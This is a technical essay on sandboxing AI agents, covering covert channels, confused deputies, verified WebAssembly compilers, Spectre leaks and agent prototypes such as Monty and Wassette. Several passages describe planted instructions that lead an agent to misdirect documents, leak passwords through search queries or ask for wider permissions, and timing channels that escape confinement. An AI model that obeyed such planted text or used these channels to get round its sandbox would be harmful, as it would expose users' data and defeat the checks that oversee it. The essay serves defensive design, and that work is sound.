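Storage channels can be hard to spot. In one of Lampson's examples, the operating system does not let one program write a file while another has it open for reading. A program that may only read files can then signal to its owner by opening and closing them, and the owner receives the signal by repeatedly trying to write. A small virtual machine makes such channels easier to find, because its designer can list everything that it lets a guest store or share. But every program that a host call passes data to must be checked in the same way. Lampson's rule was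 that a confined program may call only programs that the customer trusts or that are themselves confined. For an agent, this rule covers the search engine that receives its queries.

Covert channels are harder to block because the guest can affect the computer's speed merely by running. Lampson argued that a program can use a suitable encoding to send a message reliably through even a tiny effect, though perhaps very slowly. The host can slow the guest down or add extra activity so that outsiders see only what the customer has specified, but this may take a lot of computing resources. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

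The host can't close legitimate channels, because the customer wants the output, but it can limit how much information they carry. If a program may choose one of n values, its choice can carry at most log₂ n bits. A yes-or-no reply has n = 2, so it can carry at most one bit, and it carries that much only if the two answers are equally likely and the receiver knows what they stand for.

| What the program may send | Number of possible values, n | Most it can carry, log₂ n |
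| --- | --- | --- |
| One reply, yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One reply, yes or no, or silence | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A bill of 1 to 10,000 cents | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Twenty replies, each yes or no | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| 100 characters, each a letter or a space | 27¹⁰⁰ | About 475 bits |

The figures cover only the choice of value, so a program that can also choose when to reply may convey more. The figures are consistent with Lampson's estimate that a bill in a suitably restricted form could leak a few bits or tens of bits.

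A program limited to yes-or-no replies can still reveal a longer secret over many replies. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, so a program could reveal any one of them in 38 replies. A limit on the number of replies is a safety property, since the reply that exceeds it is a definite step. An interpreter can therefore enforce "at most twenty yes-or-no replies", even though it can't enforce "reveals nothing". Whether twenty is low enough depends on the secret, since a single reply can reveal whether a company is about to be sold.

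Lampson proposed eliminating leakage through an output by having the customer determine that output. He pointed out that a bill can be handled this way because purchase orders already are: the customer states the price, and the seller may turn the job down. Parts of an agent's work can be handled similarly. If the user fixes the recipient and wording of a message, the agent can't hide anything in them, but this works only where the user doesn't need the agent's judgement.

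### The confused deputy

Besides leaking information, an agent can also damage things. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler was in a directory called SYSX and kept statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write files in SYSX. The same directory held the company's billing records.

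The compiler could also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the billing file, which the compiler had permission to write to but the user did not. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Neither the compiler nor the operating system malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators granted the extra permission. Similarly, a developer can make an agent's existing tool dangerous by adding a new one.

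Hardy explains why having the compiler check the file name is a poor fix. The compiler can't refuse every file in SYSX, because somebody may have a legitimate reason to send output there. Refusing only the billing file leaves the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever the directory changed. Tymshare tried letting programs switch explicitly between their two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

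Capabilities remove the confusion by joining the name of a thing to the permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output instead of a file name. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the compiler never needs to check a name. The same design helps when a planted message gives an agent's program the name of a private file. If the program can open only what the host has handed it, it cannot open the file using the name alone.

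### When the agent chooses badly among its own capabilities

Capabilities prevent the attack in Hardy's case because the attacker picks the file. They don't help if the deputy properly holds a capability and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved this for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Under their basic definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for each thing the attacker wants to change, either the attacker can't affect what ends up there or the attacker could have put the same value there directly.

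In one of their examples, the attacker can write to location A but not to location B, and the deputy copies A into B. If the attacker puts 42 in A, the deputy puts 42 in B. The deputy already had its capability for B, and nobody forged or passed on a capability. In another example, the attacker supplies only a true-or-false value, and the deputy uses it to choose between writing 41 and 42.

Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities do stop every attack if the deputy can't reach anything the attacker wants to change. This restriction would prevent an email agent from sending email, and they concede that it makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

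Taint tracking, which records where values came from, catches the remaining attacks. Here again it follows data through the program, but to protect important data from untrusted influence instead of keeping secrets in. It can also stop harmless programs. A rule that no outside text may affect the user's address book would prevent an agent from being tricked into saving a criminal's bank details, but it would also prevent the agent from saving a friend's new phone number from an email. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer endorse code to declare that outside influence on it is intentional. For instance, the compiler's bill should depend on the program that the customer submits. Their guarantee doesn't cover attacks through endorsed code, so the code's author has to limit the influence in some other way.

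Much of an agent's useful work would need this kind of endorsement. Suppose an agent can read its user's mail and write to the user's accountant and landlord. A planted sentence causes it to send the tax return to the landlord. Both capabilities are genuine, and the user meant the agent to have them. The interpreter can confirm that the landlord is a permitted recipient, but not that the user wanted the landlord to have the tax return.

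The host can prevent this mistake by granting a narrower capability, such as one that can be used once to send the tax return to the accountant. The agent then has no recipient to choose. But somebody has to know before the task begins which document should go to whom, and many people use an agent partly to avoid working this out themselves.

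## What has been proved about bytecode machines, and what the hardware breaks

Limiting an agent to one narrow capability achieves little if the agent's program can overwrite the host's memory. Most security theory assumes that the machine works as its designer intended. Researchers have probably done more to prove this assumption for WebAssembly than for any other bytecode machine.

WebAssembly dates from 2015 and was designed to let browsers run untrusted code safely and at close to full speed. Johnson, Thien and colleagues, in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* ("trust, but verify"), count UCSD's p-System among its ancestors and describe Java as one of the first systems in that line to address safety. WebAssembly is also much simpler than a real processor. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, count under 200 instructions in it, compared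 with roughly 1,500 to 6,000 in x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers.

### The checks that the p-Machine lacked

A WebAssembly program comes as a module. The engine, which is the software that runs it, validates the module before running any of it. The validator goes through each function and keeps track of the types of the values that would be on the stack, without computing the values. For the sum of 2 and 3, where i32 means a 32-bit whole number, it does this:

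| Instruction | Types on the stack afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| i32.const 2 | i32 |
| i32.const 3 | i32, i32 |
| i32.add | i32 |

Without the first line, the stack would hold only one value at i32.add, which needs two, and the validator would reject the module. UCSD's and IBM's manuals describe no such check, so a p-Machine might have added whatever was in the next memory cell. The WebAssembly engine checks the bytecode itself, so it doesn't matter whether a compiler, an agent or an attacker wrote it.

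Validation can't determine which addresses a program will compute, so memory needs protection at run time. A WebAssembly module keeps its bulk data in a linear memory, a row of bytes numbered from zero, and its loads and stores can only access positions in that row. The standard requires the engine to stop a program that tries to access memory past the end. UCSD Pascal let programmers turn off range checks, but a WebAssembly programmer can't turn off this protection because the engine adds it after receiving the module.

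This protection can take little computation. Johnson and colleagues describe how Lucet, an engine that the network company Fastly used, sets aside 8 gigabytes of addresses for each module. The module can use the first 4, and the operating system stops any program that touches the other 4. Lucet computes each address by adding two numbers below 2³² to the start of this region. Their sum is below 2³³, or 8 gigabytes, so the address always falls in the module's own memory or in the guarded part, and Lucet doesn't need to compare it with a limit.

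The engine also restricts where a program can jump. Within a function, a jump can only go to the end of an enclosing block or the start of an enclosing loop. To call a function chosen at run time, a program supplies an index into a table, and the engine checks that the index is in range and that the function there has the expected type. Return addresses are outside linear memory, so no store instruction can change them. WebAssembly has no equivalent of CPF, SPR or NAT, the p-Machine instructions that let a program get around its table or leave the interpreter.

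A WebAssembly module can call only the outside functions in its list of imports, and the host decides what to supply for each one. The host can give a module nothing at all, whereas the p-System gave every program a reference to the kernel.

File access works the same way. In the first version of WASI, the call that opens a file takes the number of an open directory and a path inside it. The host looks up the number in a table it keeps for that guest, and refuses a path that leads out of the directory. A guessed number works only if the host has already put an entry there. The guest can still read everything in a directory it was given, so the host shouldn't open a user's whole home folder for a task that needs one spreadsheet.

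The core standard sets no limit on running time, but some engines offer an instruction budget (called "fuel" in Wasmtime, a widely used engine). The p-Machine's interpreter could check for the break key between any two instructions. An engine that translates bytecode into machine code has no interpreter loop, so its compiler has to insert code that counts instructions and stops the guest when the budget runs out. The budget normally covers only the guest's own instructions, so a guest can start a slow or resource-intensive host call while using almost none of its budget. The host has to limit those calls separately.

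### A proof about the language

WebAssembly's designers defined the effect of each instruction with mathematical rules. Conrad Watt rewrote these rules for Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof, and then proved the type system sound. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018), which builds on this work, describes the rules, the type system and the soundness proof as fully mechanised. The proof has two parts:

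- Progress: a validated program that hasn't finished always has a defined next step, which may be a trap, meaning an orderly stop.
- Preservation: after each step, the values in the program still have the types that the validator worked out.

A validated program starts in a well-typed state. Progress guarantees that it can take a step, and preservation guarantees that the new state is well-typed too, so the same argument applies to that state. The program therefore never reaches a situation the rules don't cover, such as an addition with only one number on the stack.

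The theorem is about the specification, so it applies to a particular engine only if that engine follows the rules, which a programmer could get wrong in many places. *Wasm SpecTec* (2023) addresses part of this problem by generating the different forms of the specification from a single source, so that they can't become inconsistent. One of these forms can be run as a program, and it passed all 23,778 of the official tests that applied to it. Passing such tests makes a mismatch less likely but can't rule it out.

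A type system can also rule out leaks that a monitor checking one run at a time can't, because a validator checks both branches before the program runs. *CT-Wasm* (2018) adds types to WebAssembly that separate secret from public data, with machine-checked proofs about information flow and about running times that don't depend on secrets. Only trusted code may mark secret data as public. The extension is meant for cryptography, where programmers know in advance which values are secret. It would help less with an agent's mail, where almost any sentence might be confidential and useful output nearly always depends on what the mail says.

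### Proofs about the machine code

Most engines compile bytecode into machine code for speed, so users have to trust the compiler. *Debugging Performance Issues in WebAssembly Runtimes via Mutation-based Inference* (2026) describes Cranelift, the compiler inside Wasmtime, as lightweight, at about 200,000 lines of code.

Compilers that optimise code after adding the safety checks are a particular worry. Johnson and colleagues report that the Lucet compiler once moved a check while optimising a loop, which let a malicious module read memory outside its sandbox.

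Bosamiya and colleagues responded by writing a new compiler, vWasm, with a machine-checked proof. They proved that any program the compiler accepts, even a malicious one, never accesses memory outside its permitted region once compiled, however many steps it runs. The proof assumes that the program starts at a valid place in its code and that its sandbox is of reasonable size.

vWasm's sandboxing stage works mainly by truncating addresses. Suppose the sandbox has 65,536 bytes and the guest writes to address 70,000. vWasm keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the address, so the write goes to 4,464, which is inside the sandbox. Under the standard, the program should stop instead. Under vWasm, it may continue with corrupted data, but the host is safe.

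vWasm's theorem guarantees only that the compiled program stays inside its memory, not that it computes the right answer. Random testing during development found more than fifteen errors that could produce wrong results, none of which threatened the sandbox. This narrower guarantee is a sensible trade for confinement, because it let Bosamiya and colleagues leave the first stage of the compiler unproved. But the proof doesn't help a host that relies on the guest to add up an invoice correctly.

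The proof also depends on the correctness of the proof tool and the software beneath it, the mathematical model of the processor, the code that prints the machine instructions, and the assembler. On thirty benchmark programs, vWasm's output ran two to three times faster than interpreters on average but 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than other compilers' output. The sandbox checks took only about 0.2% of the running time. Nearly all of the slowness came from the simple, unproved first stage, and improving that stage would not require changing the proof.

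The same team built rWasm, which translates WebAssembly into the restricted part of Rust that rules out memory errors, then uses the Rust compiler to compile it. Building rWasm took about one person-month, compared with two person-years for vWasm, and the compiled programs ran only 3% to 26% slower than on three of the four fastest engines tested. Users must trust the whole Rust compiler, which is large and has no proof like vWasm's. I expect most developers would accept that, since many already trust it for other software.

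Another approach is to check the compiler's output without changing the compiler. Johnson and colleagues built VeriWasm, a checker of about 3,000 lines for the machine code that Lucet produces. It labels each register as holding the start of the module's linear memory, a number below 2³², or an unknown value. It accepts an access to linear memory only if the address is the start of that memory plus numbers below 2³². After a function call, it assumes the called function may have changed every register. It also checks the use of the stack, global variables and jumps.

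VeriWasm caught all eleven flaws collected from earlier sandboxing systems. It also passed 119 harmless modules without a false alarm, including 103 that Fastly's customers were using. Most modules took less than twenty seconds to check, which is fine for a nightly build but slow for an agent that writes a new program every minute.

Johnson and colleagues proved that a program VeriWasm accepts cannot break out of its sandbox. During the proof, they found several checks they had forgotten. However, the proof covers a simplified language of nineteen instructions, and not the software that reads real machine code and translates it into that language.

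Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm missed a sandbox escape in Lucet and Wasmtime because its specification treated signed and unsigned numbers incorrectly. As far as I can tell, the proof's logic was sound but its model of the processor was wrong. The model in such a proof therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the theorem.

### How far production compilers have come

Nobody has proved a whole industrial WebAssembly compiler correct, but researchers have started on the most dangerous parts. One of these is instruction selection, the stage that chooses machine instructions for each operation. *CLIR* (2026) describes how Cranelift's developers write this stage as rules, which are easier to verify than ordinary code. Each rule matches a pattern in the program and gives the instructions to replace it.

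*Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Arrival, a tool that follows chains of these rules from start to finish. For each chain, it uses an automatic solver to check whether the machine instructions always have the same effect as the original operation. It takes the meaning of most instructions from the chip designer Arm's official machine-readable description, which reduces the risk of modelling mistakes like VeriWasm's. Arrival proved 10,807 of the 10,834 applicable cases. The solver ran out of time on the other 27, mostly divisions and remainders.

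Arrival also found an error that an earlier tool had passed as correct. An 8-bit signed number runs from −128 to 127, so when a program divides −128 by −1, the answer, 128, does not fit and the program should stop. Cranelift tested for −128 by subtracting 1 and checking for overflow, but it did the subtraction with 32 bits, where −129 fits, so the test never triggered. WebAssembly has no 8-bit arithmetic type, so its sandbox was not at risk, though other users of Cranelift might have got wrong results.

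The 2025 results cover only Arm's 64-bit processors and the first version of WebAssembly, and they leave out vector instructions, control flow and the optimisations that Cranelift makes before selecting instructions. An Arrival co-author wrote in *The new rule verifier* (Jang, 2026), a January discussion among Cranelift's developers, that the tool could also handle the rules for those optimisations, though some details were unfinished, and that the team planned to merge it into the main project in the spring.

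OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* traces a sandbox escape in Wasmtime, disclosed in April 2026, to an error in instruction selection on Arm processors. Arrival had covered that stage on that hardware, but only for WebAssembly 1.0, and the flaw affected only modules with 64-bit memories, which were added later. A proof about version 1.0 is of limited use to a host that leaves newer features on, so a host for agents should probably disable any feature that its guests don't need.

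Other compilers are at a similar stage. Researchers checked the Arm output of LLVM, a much larger compiler that some WebAssembly engines use, and found 40 previously unknown errors (SPLASH programming conference, 2025). Another group presented an instruction selector for RISC-V processors, with proofs in the Lean proof assistant, at an LLVM meeting (2026).

### What stays possible inside a perfect sandbox

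The Pascal program that wrote to element 12 of a ten-element array could do nearly the same thing in WebAssembly. The address would still be inside the module's linear memory, so the engine would allow the program to overwrite some of its other data.

Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel pointed out in 2020 that C programs compiled to WebAssembly keep arrays and many of their variables side by side in linear memory, where an overflow in one can change another. WebAssembly also lacks some protections that C programs normally get from the operating system, such as constants that can't be overwritten.

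For an agent, the damage could spread through a permitted call. Suppose a guest reads an attached file and then emails a summary to the user's accountant, whose address it keeps in memory. A malformed attachment overflows an array and overwrites that address. The guest then calls the host's email function, as it is allowed to, and sends the summary to a stranger without ever escaping the sandbox. The host could have prevented this by setting the recipient itself and keeping the address outside the guest's memory.

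In principle, people could also prove the guest's own code correct. *CHC-based Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs* (2026) presents a tool that tries to do this without help from the programmer, which would suit code that an agent has just written. But its test programs were only 213 to 1,511 bytes, and the tool may raise false alarms on instructions it doesn't support. Such tools might soon be able to verify small scripts, but the Python interpreter that many agents would run inside WebAssembly is far larger.

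The proofs also don't cover what happens inside a host call. Bosamiya and colleagues assume that the host doesn't offer overly permissive functions, and they explicitly exclude confused deputies. vWasm can guarantee that a guest deletes files only through the host's delete function, but this doesn't protect the files if that function deletes whatever it is asked to. *Iris-Wasm*, by Rao, Georges and colleagues, provides a machine-checked logic for reasoning about modules joined through imports and exports, so one could in theory specify a host function and reason about its effects. Someone would still have to specify what the function should do, which is most of the difficulty for a function like "send an email on the user's behalf".

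### Results that the processor throws away

All these proofs apply to a processor that carries out instructions in order and leaves nothing behind except their results. A real processor can do many other steps in the time it takes to fetch a value from main memory, so when the next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived, the processor predicts what will happen and works ahead. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that if the prediction is wrong, the processor discards this work and restores its registers. Designers had therefore assumed that such mistakes were harmless.

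The restoration is incomplete, however, because data the processor fetched while working ahead may remain in its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program can later find out what the cache holds, because cached data arrives sooner.

This matters for a sandbox because many safety checks are branches. The code tests whether a position is inside a table and continues only if it is. A processor that predicts "inside" may briefly read a value outside the table before the test finishes. When the test fails, the processor discards the value, but the cache may now hold a trace that depends on it.

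*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) explains mathematically why a correct processor can still leak information. Let σ be the state that the instruction set defines, such as registers and memory, and let μ be the processor's full internal state, including its caches. A function R maps each internal state to the state the instruction set defines, so R(μ) = σ. The processor is correct if σ always changes according to the instruction set's rules. But many values of μ correspond to the same σ, and a program's running time depends on μ. A program with a clock can therefore learn something about μ that σ doesn't contain.

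The vWasm theorem is about σ and remains true. It rules out forbidden accesses that the processor commits, but not those it starts and then discards. Bosamiya and colleagues say that speculative execution is outside their scope.

Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine at Google, concluded that on most processors of the time, and in most languages that offer a clock, a program could obey every rule of the language and still read any memory in its own process. Language rules alone could therefore no longer protect one program's data from another in the same process. The team built working demonstrations in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly. They also list interpreters as vulnerable, because the loop that picks the code for each instruction relies on predicted jumps, so even a slow, simple p-code interpreter is not automatically safe.

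The leak reveals data but can't change anything, so an agent couldn't use it to delete a file. It was also fairly slow. The C++ demonstration read over 1,000 bytes per second with a precise clock, and the JavaScript one read over 10 bytes per second with a coarse clock. At 10 bytes per second, an attacker could read a 40-character password in four seconds if they knew where it was, but searching a gigabyte of memory would take about three years.

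### Coarser clocks, separate processes and hardened compilers

Mcilroy and colleagues show that making the clock less precise only slows the leak. On a 3 GHz processor, the difference in access time between fast and slow cached data might be 9 cycles, or 3 nanoseconds, whereas programs typically get a clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds. But if a program repeats the operation 334 times, the differences add up to more than one tick. More generally, they show that some number of repetitions is enough to reveal the difference on any clock that keeps roughly correct time.

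A bytecode machine can go further and offer no clock at all. WebAssembly has no instruction for reading the time, so a guest gets a clock only if the host supplies one, directly or indirectly. Two threads that share memory can make a clock, since one can count while the other works, and Chrome temporarily disabled shared memory for this reason. A web server that puts the time in its replies also provides a clock, though a poor one, and an outsider may be able to time the guest's messages. An agent that only transforms text could do without all of these, but one that browses the web has to exchange messages with servers.

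Compilers can also add instructions that stop the processor from working ahead. In Chrome's JavaScript engine, doing this at every branch made a standard benchmark 2.8 times slower. Methods that force suspicious addresses to harmless values caused smaller slowdowns, between 10% and 20%, but covered fewer cases. They were also fragile. An engineer once added an optimisation that unintentionally removed some of the protective code because, by the official rules, that code had no effect. The team found no workable software defence for one variety of the problem.

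Chrome's developers decided instead to rely on separate processes for different websites, so that a page that reads all the memory it can reach finds mostly its own data. The same approach works for agents and is probably the best default, but it isn't a complete answer. Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Swivel* that programs in different processes can still share a processor's prediction hardware, so one program can influence the predictions and make another leak its secrets. This attack is considerably harder. Separate processes also start more slowly, which matters to companies that run thousands of small guests on each machine.

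Swivel is a modified version of Lucet that compiles WebAssembly into short, straight runs of code. Jumps happen only between these runs, and each run forces its own memory addresses into the sandbox, without relying on a check made elsewhere. Even a wrongly predicted path should then read only the guest's own memory. To stop guests from influencing one another's predictions, Swivel offers either a randomised defence, which makes such attacks harder, or a deterministic one, which is meant to eliminate them. Disselkoen and colleagues measured the slowdown on a standard set of programs compared with ordinary Lucet:

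| Version of Swivel | Randomised: average | Randomised: worst | Deterministic: average | Deterministic: worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software only | 3.4% | 10.3% | 47.3% | 86.1% |
| With Intel security features | 2.6% | 6.1% | 96.3% | 240.2% |

The ranking can change for short jobs. In a web server test, filling in a page template took 21 milliseconds with ordinary Lucet, 124 with the randomised software version and 35 with the deterministic one. The randomised version has to copy the guest's code to a new location at every start. An agent that starts a fresh guest for each small tool call would have this delay every time, although a tenth of a second is short compared with the time a language model usually takes to reply.

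Disselkoen and colleagues also tried three demonstration attacks. On an older Intel processor, all three worked against ordinary Lucet and none worked against the software-only versions of Swivel. On a newer processor, they could reproduce only one against ordinary Lucet, and Swivel stopped it. They think the other two might work there with more effort, so the failure to reproduce them is weak evidence that newer hardware is safer.

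Swivel assumes that its compiler is correct and that the host process contains no secrets. vWasm's proof covers its compiler but excludes speculative execution. As far as I know, nobody has combined the two, so a developer who wants both guarantees has to combine separate layers.

By 2026, some defences had become routine. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notice about the April flaw states that Wasmtime enables its Spectre mitigations by default, and that hosts with these enabled were not affected. The underlying conflict remains because processors still work ahead to gain speed. I think an engine's default settings usefully reduce risk but don't justify keeping another user's secrets in the same process.

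### When timing leaks matter for an agent

Speculative leaks matter most when an attacker can influence the code a guest runs, the guest's process can reach memory that holds secrets, and the guest can measure time and send out what it finds. An attacker could meet the first condition by planting an instruction that makes an agent write a malicious program. The other conditions depend mostly on how the developer has set up the host.

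The risk is clearest with passwords and access keys. Turn gives the guest only a handle and keeps the real key in the host, but if guest and host share a process, the key is in memory that a speculative read might reach. A developer can fix this by keeping the keys in a separate process that makes the outside calls itself. The added delay is tiny compared with a network request.

A cloud company that runs many customers' agents in a single process needs to move them into separate processes, use a hardened compiler or do both, because one customer's guest might otherwise read another's documents. A person who runs one agent on a laptop, in its own process and with no keys inside, has much less reason to worry. If that agent can read private mail and send messages, an attacker could get the mail far more easily by asking the agent for it than by measuring the cache.

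## Prototypes that run an agent's code inside a small machine

The proofs about WebAssembly engines don't show how much an agent can do inside one. Several developers have now built agents that run code in these engines. The guest is either code the agent has written or a tool it uses.

### A coding agent without a shell

Monperrus's coding agent can run code only as WebAssembly and has seven tools. Three read, create and edit files, one compiles Rust into WebAssembly, and one runs the result under Wasmtime. The other two search the public index of Rust packages and download a package's source code.

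In one run, the agent sorted a list of fruit:

1. It called `write_file` to create `input.txt`, containing the lines apple, banana and cherry, in a folder named `wasi_agent_run`.
2. It called `write_file` again to create a Rust program that reads `/work/input.txt`, sorts the lines in reverse and writes them to `/work/output.txt`.
3. It called `compile_rust_to_wasm`, which produced a module of 1.79 megabytes.
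4. It called `wasmtime_exec` with the argument `dirs` set to `wasi_agent_run::/work`. The left half names a folder on the host, and the right half is the name that the guest sees. Wasmtime opened only that folder to the program.
5. The program printed that it had written three lines, and this text went back to the model. The agent then read `output.txt` to check the result.

The log entry for step 4 contains the tool's name, the module's path and the same `dirs` text. That text is both the permission and its record, so the two can't differ. An ordinary coding agent's log would show a shell command, and somebody would have to work out which files it could have changed.

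The entry shows the most the program could have changed, but doesn't list the actual changes. In this run the shared folder also held the program's source code and compiled module. The program could have overwritten either, and a later run might then have executed code other than what the log shows the agent compiling. That code would still have run inside WebAssembly, but the log would have been misleading. Keeping data in a separate folder avoids the problem.

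### Does the log list every side effect?

Monperrus makes the stronger claim that a turn's possible side effects are "exactly" the files named in calls to `write_file` and `str_replace` plus the directories named in `dirs`. But several of the agent's other tools have effects that are not on this list.

| Tool | Effect outside the guest | On the list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `write_file`, `str_replace` | Changes the named file | Yes |
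| `wasmtime_exec` | Lets the guest change files in the named directories | Yes |
| `compile_rust_to_wasm` | Writes a module to a path that the model chooses | No |
| `cargo_install` | Requests a package from an outside server and saves its source code | No |
| `cargo_search` | Sends a search phrase to an outside server | No |
| `read_file` | Adds the file's contents to the model's input | No |

The missing file changes are easy to add because the log also records the calls that made them. The corrected list would still be finite and machine-readable, which is the most useful part of the claim.

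The search tool is a bigger problem because it sends text off the computer. A model that followed a planted instruction could put a password in the search phrase. The password would go to the package index's operators, not directly to the attacker, but under Lampson's rule the user would have to trust those operators as well. Similarly, if another company hosts the model, everything `read_file` returns goes to that company.

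A changed file can also have effects after the turn ends. Suppose `write_file` alters a script that the computer runs at startup. The script will then run outside WebAssembly, with the user's full authority. The log would list the script but not what it later did. A host therefore needs to restrict the file tools to the task's folder as strictly as it restricts `dirs`.

### What the design still trusts

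The Rust compiler runs on the host. Monperrus points out that it translates the agent's code without running it, which removes a large risk, but it still processes source code that an attacker may have influenced. A Rust source file can also name other files for the compiler to include, which is how this agent adds downloaded packages to its programs. The `dirs` argument doesn't limit what the compiler can read, so the host has to restrict that separately, for example by running the compiler in a container. The design's security also depends on Wasmtime, which had a sandbox escape as recently as April 2026.

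Even a flawless compiler and runtime would not make the guest's output safe for the model to read. If a program prints a planted instruction from a stranger's file, the model receives it just as if it had opened the file itself. Package descriptions and source code reach the model in the same way, and anyone can publish a package. The same model also chooses which file to write and which directory to open next.

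Each run has a default budget of 20 billion WebAssembly instructions. Monperrus prefers this to a time limit, which may stop a working program on a busy computer or interrupt a program between two file updates. A program that has to update two files can also exhaust its instruction budget after the first, so his claim that a program that runs out stops with nothing half-applied is true of a single instruction but not of a whole task. The budget's advantage over a time limit is that the same program with the same inputs stops at the same point every time, so a developer can reproduce the failure.

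### Three other machines

Three other builds use the same basic design but give the guest different things to call.

| Build | Guest | Available from the start | What the host can add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monperrus's agent | Rust programs that the agent writes | Text output, a clock | Directories |
| Monty | Python that the agent writes | Text output, a clock, random numbers | Functions, selected parts of host objects, directories |
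| MicroPython in WebAssembly | Python that the agent writes | Text output | Functions, read-only directories |
| Wassette | Tools, often downloaded | Replies to the agent, a clock | Directories, network addresses, environment variables |

Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is the closest of these to a p-code machine. It translates a subset of Python into its own bytecode and runs it in an interpreter written in Rust. Pydantic's *Monty* gives an example program that works out how long a chocolate bar could power a 10-watt bulb. When the program calls a host function, `nutrition('chocolate bar')`, the interpreter pauses and passes the function's name and argument to the host. The host runs the function and returns 230 kilocalories, and the interpreter resumes. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie, the answer is 230 × 4,184 / (10 × 3,600), or 26.7 hours.

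The pause is a good place for an execution boundary because the host receives a named request with its arguments before any action is taken. The host can also save the paused program, which takes a few kilobytes according to Pydantic, and resume it after a person approves the request. This makes it practical to hold a request instead of refusing it at once.

Pydantic's *Security Model* warns that a host function runs with the full authority of the host process, so one that fetches any address it receives gives the guest unrestricted access to the network.

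Monty limits running time, memory and the depth of recursion (functions calling themselves). Like Wasmtime's instruction budget, the time limit covers only the guest's own execution, so there is a separate limit on the number of pauses. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code examine the then-current release and reported that the limits appeared to work as advertised.

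Willison's own build runs one interpreter inside another. Willison compiled MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers, to a 362-kilobyte WebAssembly file. The file includes the whole interpreter because Python programs can create new code while they run. The interpreter keeps variables between one piece of code and the next by calling a host function that waits until the agent has more code to run.

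An AI coding agent wrote the 78 lines of C that connect the guest's Python to host functions. Willison, who is not a C programmer, argues that a fatal flaw in this code could at worst make the guest fail with an error, because the code also runs inside WebAssembly. This is nearly right, but a memory error could also change the arguments of a host call. The guest's Python can already choose those arguments, so an attacker gains little if the host function checks them.

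Willison set the default budget to 20 million instructions but isn't confident in that number. It is a thousandth of Monperrus's budget, and each step of a Python program uses many WebAssembly instructions because an interpreter carries it out. The plugin that gives an agent this sandbox cuts off output to the model after 10,000 characters by default, according to PyPI's *Run Python code in a MicroPython/WASM sandbox*. This limit keeps a runaway program from flooding the model with text, but it doesn't block a planted instruction, which can be as short as a sentence.

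### Wassette and the question of who grants permission

Microsoft's Wassette runs each tool inside a virtual machine as a WebAssembly component, a module with a typed description of its functions. The agent calls the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A component starts with no access to files, the network or environment variables, which are named settings that often contain access keys.

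In Microsoft's launch demonstration of Wassette, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot loaded a component that reports the time and another that fetches web pages. Copilot asked the user before loading each one, and asked again before the second could contact opensource.microsoft.com. The demonstrators had first switched off Copilot's built-in fetch and browser tools to make sure it would use the web-fetching component. Anyone who wants Wassette to confine an agent has to do the same, because those tools don't go through Wassette.

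Microsoft's *MCP Threat Model* (2025) treats the agent as untrusted and puts the checks in the runtime, which the agent is supposed to be unable to interfere with. Yet Microsoft's *Built-in Tools* lists tools that grant a component access to files, network addresses and environment variables. A component can't widen its own access, but an agent that has read a planted instruction can ask to widen it. The remaining safeguard is the user's confirmation in software such as Copilot, and it is missing if the agent runs without asking. Microsoft's launch post suggests telling a stuck agent to "please fix the permission errors", which may get people used to approving such requests.

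Giving each component its own permissions also doesn't stop data from moving between components. In Microsoft's example, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to read the system's password file and post it to the attacker's site. Wassette blocks this because neither the file nor the site is on any component's list of permissions. But if one component may read the user's letters and another may post to a public forum, the model can copy a letter from the first to the second. Preventing that would require something like taint tracking across components.

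Microsoft's claim that the sandbox prevents covert channels is too strong, because a component can still signal through its running time, as any guest can. Components can apparently read a clock as well, since the time component worked without a separate permission. Monty's guests can also read a clock by default, although the host can freeze it.

### How much useful work fits

Monperrus's demonstrations were small. In one, the agent printed the first ten prime numbers and then edited the program to add their sum. In another, it needed a package for handling JSON, a common data format. It downloaded one, read the source code and saw that the package required an experimental version of Rust. It then chose a simpler package, fixed a compiler error and got the program to work.

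Monperrus concedes that this goes smoothly only for small packages with no dependencies. Packages need a real package manager if they have build scripts (programs that run during compilation), macros that run inside the compiler, or a long chain of dependencies. For now, his answer is to choose a different package. The restriction is partly a benefit, since build scripts and such macros would run a stranger's code on the host. But the agent can't build the many existing Rust projects that rely on them.

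Pydantic has much more evidence, though for a different kind of work. In October 2026 the company compared agents that call tools one at a time with agents that write Python programs to call the same tools. Monty ran the programs. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* reports 5,276 graded runs across five applications and eight models. On long tasks, writing code raised the success rate for seven of the eight models, and the largest increase was from 14% to 58%. The eighth succeeded every time with either method. All eight used less text, by 9% to 70%.

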